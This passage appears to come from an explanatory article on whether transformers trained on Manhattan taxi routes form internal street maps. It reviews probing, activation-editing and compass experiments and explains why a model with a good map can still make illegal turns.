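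Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". By their definition, a model recovers a map if the sequences it can produce are exactly the legal ones, so any model that makes such errors fails. This definition covers only a model's output, but others drew conclusions about the model's internal representation. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article, reported that the model had not formed an accurate internal map. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, likewise interpreted the result as a frequent failure to encode the street network in the hidden states.

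The news article also says that detours made all the navigation models fail, and quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy to 67%. That fits the models trained on shortest paths, but the random-walk model was unaffected until detours were very frequent.

### Inside the random-walk model

In September 2026, Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas reopened the question in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the hidden states of the random-walk model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from rides that passed through it to get a code for it, then compared the hidden states from new rides with these codes. At layer 18, the closest code was the right one at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

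To test whether the model also represented how streets connect intersections, the researchers trained eight probes, one for each direction, to predict from the hidden state which intersection the taxi would reach by going that way. For intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right for 89.2% of legal moves, with more than 4,500 intersections to choose from. A linear probe could also predict the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from their codes, with an R² of 0.988. The same probe reached only 0.53 and 0.47 on an untrained network.

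The position edit mentioned earlier tests whether the model uses this code. The researchers put the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the code for its real intersection, and added the code for another intersection one move from the destination in a different direction. If the model gets the taxi's position from this code, it should make the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections they could test. By a stricter standard, it worked in more than half of the test scenes for 94.0% of the intersections. On average, the edit raised the probability of the correct turn from 10.0% to 56.9%.

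The edit shows only that the model uses its position code to choose a single move. A network that had learned a long list of rules such as "from this corner to that one, go north" could pass the same test. For longer trips, Beckmann and colleagues found something like a compass, a circle in the hidden states where the position on the circle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi travelled in that direction over the next 12 moves, with the same median deviation.

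Removing the compass hardly changed the share of legal turns, which stayed above 99%. But the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing an equally large random part of the hidden state left that share at 94%. The model therefore uses different internal signals to stay on real streets and to head for the destination.

This is the best evidence so far of a network that meets both conditions for a spatial representation, match and use. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not show that the model uses the layout of latitudes and longitudes that their probe found. The compass partly fills this gap, since the direction to a destination depends on the relative positions of two places.

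### Why a model with a map leaves the road

The model still makes illegal turns, which Beckmann and colleagues trace to how it stores intersections. Its hidden states have 1,600 dimensions, but most of the variation among the more than 4,500 intersection codes fits into 244, so the codes overlap. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees (90 would mean no overlap), so a state that contains one intersection's code also partly matches another's.

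Noise can more easily put the wrong intersection ahead when the signal for the right one is weak. At a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers later restored weak signals, the nearest neighbour's signal would typically be about 340, so noise would have to add another 169 to put it ahead. At 244, a typical strength just before one common kind of error, noise would have to add only 81.

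The signal tends to weaken when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. The taxi is often in this situation with the random pairs of start and destination that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. These pairs are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training rides. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated this test, which they call the stress test, the model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. States where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left made up 5.4% of all states in the test but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. In ordinary rides, such states make up only 0.1% of the total.

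The illegal turns arise in different ways. In about a quarter of them, the code for a wrong but fairly similar intersection was the strongest. In 29%, the strongest code had little in common with the right one. In 24%, the right code was still the strongest, but several wrong ones together pushed the model towards an illegal turn. Most of the rest occurred when a signal for giving up and stopping was active.

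An experiment on healthy rides supports this explanation. When the researchers added the code of a wrong intersection to the hidden states, the model's next turn became illegal in up to 48% of cases. Every one of these turns would have been legal at the intersection whose code they had added, so the model was using a correct map but had the wrong location.

This also weakens the comparison with randomly mislabelled routes. Random mislabelling resembles typing errors, but a wrong position code can produce a turn that fits the streets around a different corner. The program that reconstructs the map has to add a false street to account for such a turn, so it could draw a very inaccurate map of Manhattan even if the streets encoded inside the model are nearly all correct.

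The overlap does less damage than one might expect, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar codes. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can recover its position from the codes of the last few intersections. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found the same grouping by legal moves in networks trained on Othello and on simple movement problems. They took it as a sign that the networks had learned which moves are allowed rather than the state of the game. The Manhattan model also groups intersections this way, but its codes still distinguish nearly all of them.

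### Repairing the position signal

In the detour test, Beckmann and colleagues forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time. The model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of 10,000 rides and stopped at the wrong place on another 10.7%. A single forced turn disturbed the position code no more than one of the model's own turns. But many forced turns together took the taxi far from its destination on very unusual routes, where the signal is weak.

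The researchers then strengthened the correct position after every move, by adding the right intersection's code to the hidden state at layer 11.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test, rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour test, rides that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair removed about two thirds of the failures in the stress test but only about a quarter in the detour test, so a weak position signal explains part of the detour problem but perhaps not most of it. Because the repair gives the model its correct position, the improvement shows that the rest of the network can use a clear position signal, but not that the model could produce one unaided.

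The compression test mostly measures how hard the remaining trip is, which is not what it was meant to measure. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the hidden states encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest. A continuation to the farthest destinations is about 85 moves long, so 30 of them contain roughly 2,550 turns, and one bad turn fails the pair.

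A high compression score can also be misleading, because a model can give the same wrong continuations for two routes. Very early in its training, a similar model scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had already suspected in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that the original tests required too much planning. They trained a much smaller but equally deep model on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once, and tested it only on trips that need at most 50 moves. Its compression score was 0.65. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the same model on the original test, it scored 0.523, nearly the same as the large model. Much of the apparent gain in compression therefore came from the easier trips.

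### Good routes without a good map

Beckmann and colleagues also applied their measurements to the other models. The small model in the last row is the one from Teoh and colleagues.

| Model | Intersections the codes identify reliably (%) | Intersections where the position edit mostly works (%) | Stress test, rides without an illegal turn (%) | Detour test, rides that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
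| Shortest paths | 12.7 | 14.9 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1 | 16.9 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |

For the models trained on shortest paths, the original conclusion largely holds. The first found the shortest route on 97% of ordinary trips, yet its position codes were poor and the edits rarely worked. It did have a compass, which may be enough for many trips when combined with familiar sequences of turns. In a separate experiment, a trained probe decoded this model's position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with only 53.9% for averaged codes. But the edit worked less often with the probe's directions than with the averaged codes, so the model did not rely more on the directions that gave the more accurate reading.

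The two random-walk models have about equally good maps, but the small one goes off the road less than half as often. It also loses its position less often, with the wrong code ranked highest in 0.56% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large model.

A model can therefore have a map and still produce bad routes. The same caution applies to tests on large language models. A model that puts a museum on the wrong day, or fails to describe the way back along a route, may represent the city's layout poorly, or it may represent the layout well but lose track of its place in it. To tell these apart, a researcher can check whether failures increase with the length of the route while the model's answers about single places stay accurate.

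### Wandering and taking the shortest way

Training on random walks gave a much better map than training on shortest paths, and the amount of training text doesn't explain the difference. The model trained on shortest paths with traffic is the same size as the large random-walk model and processed more tokens in training, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. A more likely reason is that a taxi on the shortest path rarely makes an odd turn, so the model seldom has to work out where such a turn leads.

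Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar difference in a much smaller setting. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four-by-four grids of places. The places had random two-letter names that changed with every grid, so the model had to work out each layout from the prompt. One model learned to continue random walks. Another received a walk that visits every place once and had to give the shortest path between two of the places.

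To see how each model keeps track of position, the researchers erased the hidden states of all earlier direction words ("NORTH", "EAST") before a given layer. The random-walk model had to complete a loop back to its starting point. For loops of four to twelve moves, it failed almost completely when they erased these states before the early layers, but erasing them at layer 8 or later made no difference. By then, the model had combined the moves into a position and no longer needed the earlier words' hidden states. A probe could also read the places' coordinates from layer 8, with an R² of 0.93.

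The shortest-path model's accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer, with no such turning point, and depended on the direction words throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this pattern as step-by-step tracking of position. The model solved every trip of the kind it had trained on but only 3.6% of straight trips across a five-by-five grid. The random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on grids of that size.

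They then continued the shortest-path model's training with random walks in the prompts. The model got better at larger grids but kept its step-by-step method. This suggests that a model may not replace a method that already works just because it later sees more varied routes, although the task was still to find the shortest path.

The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different tasks and the researchers tested them on different questions. The random-walk model's grid also has only 16 places, and its map lasts only as long as the prompt, while the Manhattan model stores its map permanently. Still, the two models track their positions in a similar way. Removing information about past moves from the Manhattan model's hidden states left the current intersection readable 99.0% of the time, but removing information about past positions cut this to 14.8%.

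### One network and one city

Unlike a general language model, the Manhattan network was trained only on routes through a single map, and its vocabulary consists of labels for intersections, eight directions and a stop symbol. Each intersection appears about a million times on average in the random-walk data. No town appears in ordinary text so often or in such an orderly way. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn a map from text and use it, but it does not show that a model trained on books and web pages does so.

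The network also has fewer ways to answer than a large language model. When a large language model gives directions from Times Square to Wall Street, it may be using a written statement that two corners are 800 metres apart, sentences that link Wall Street with the Stock Exchange, or coordinates it can calculate from. The network has none of these. To repeat the Manhattan analysis on a large language model, a researcher would first have to find trips for which these sources don't help.
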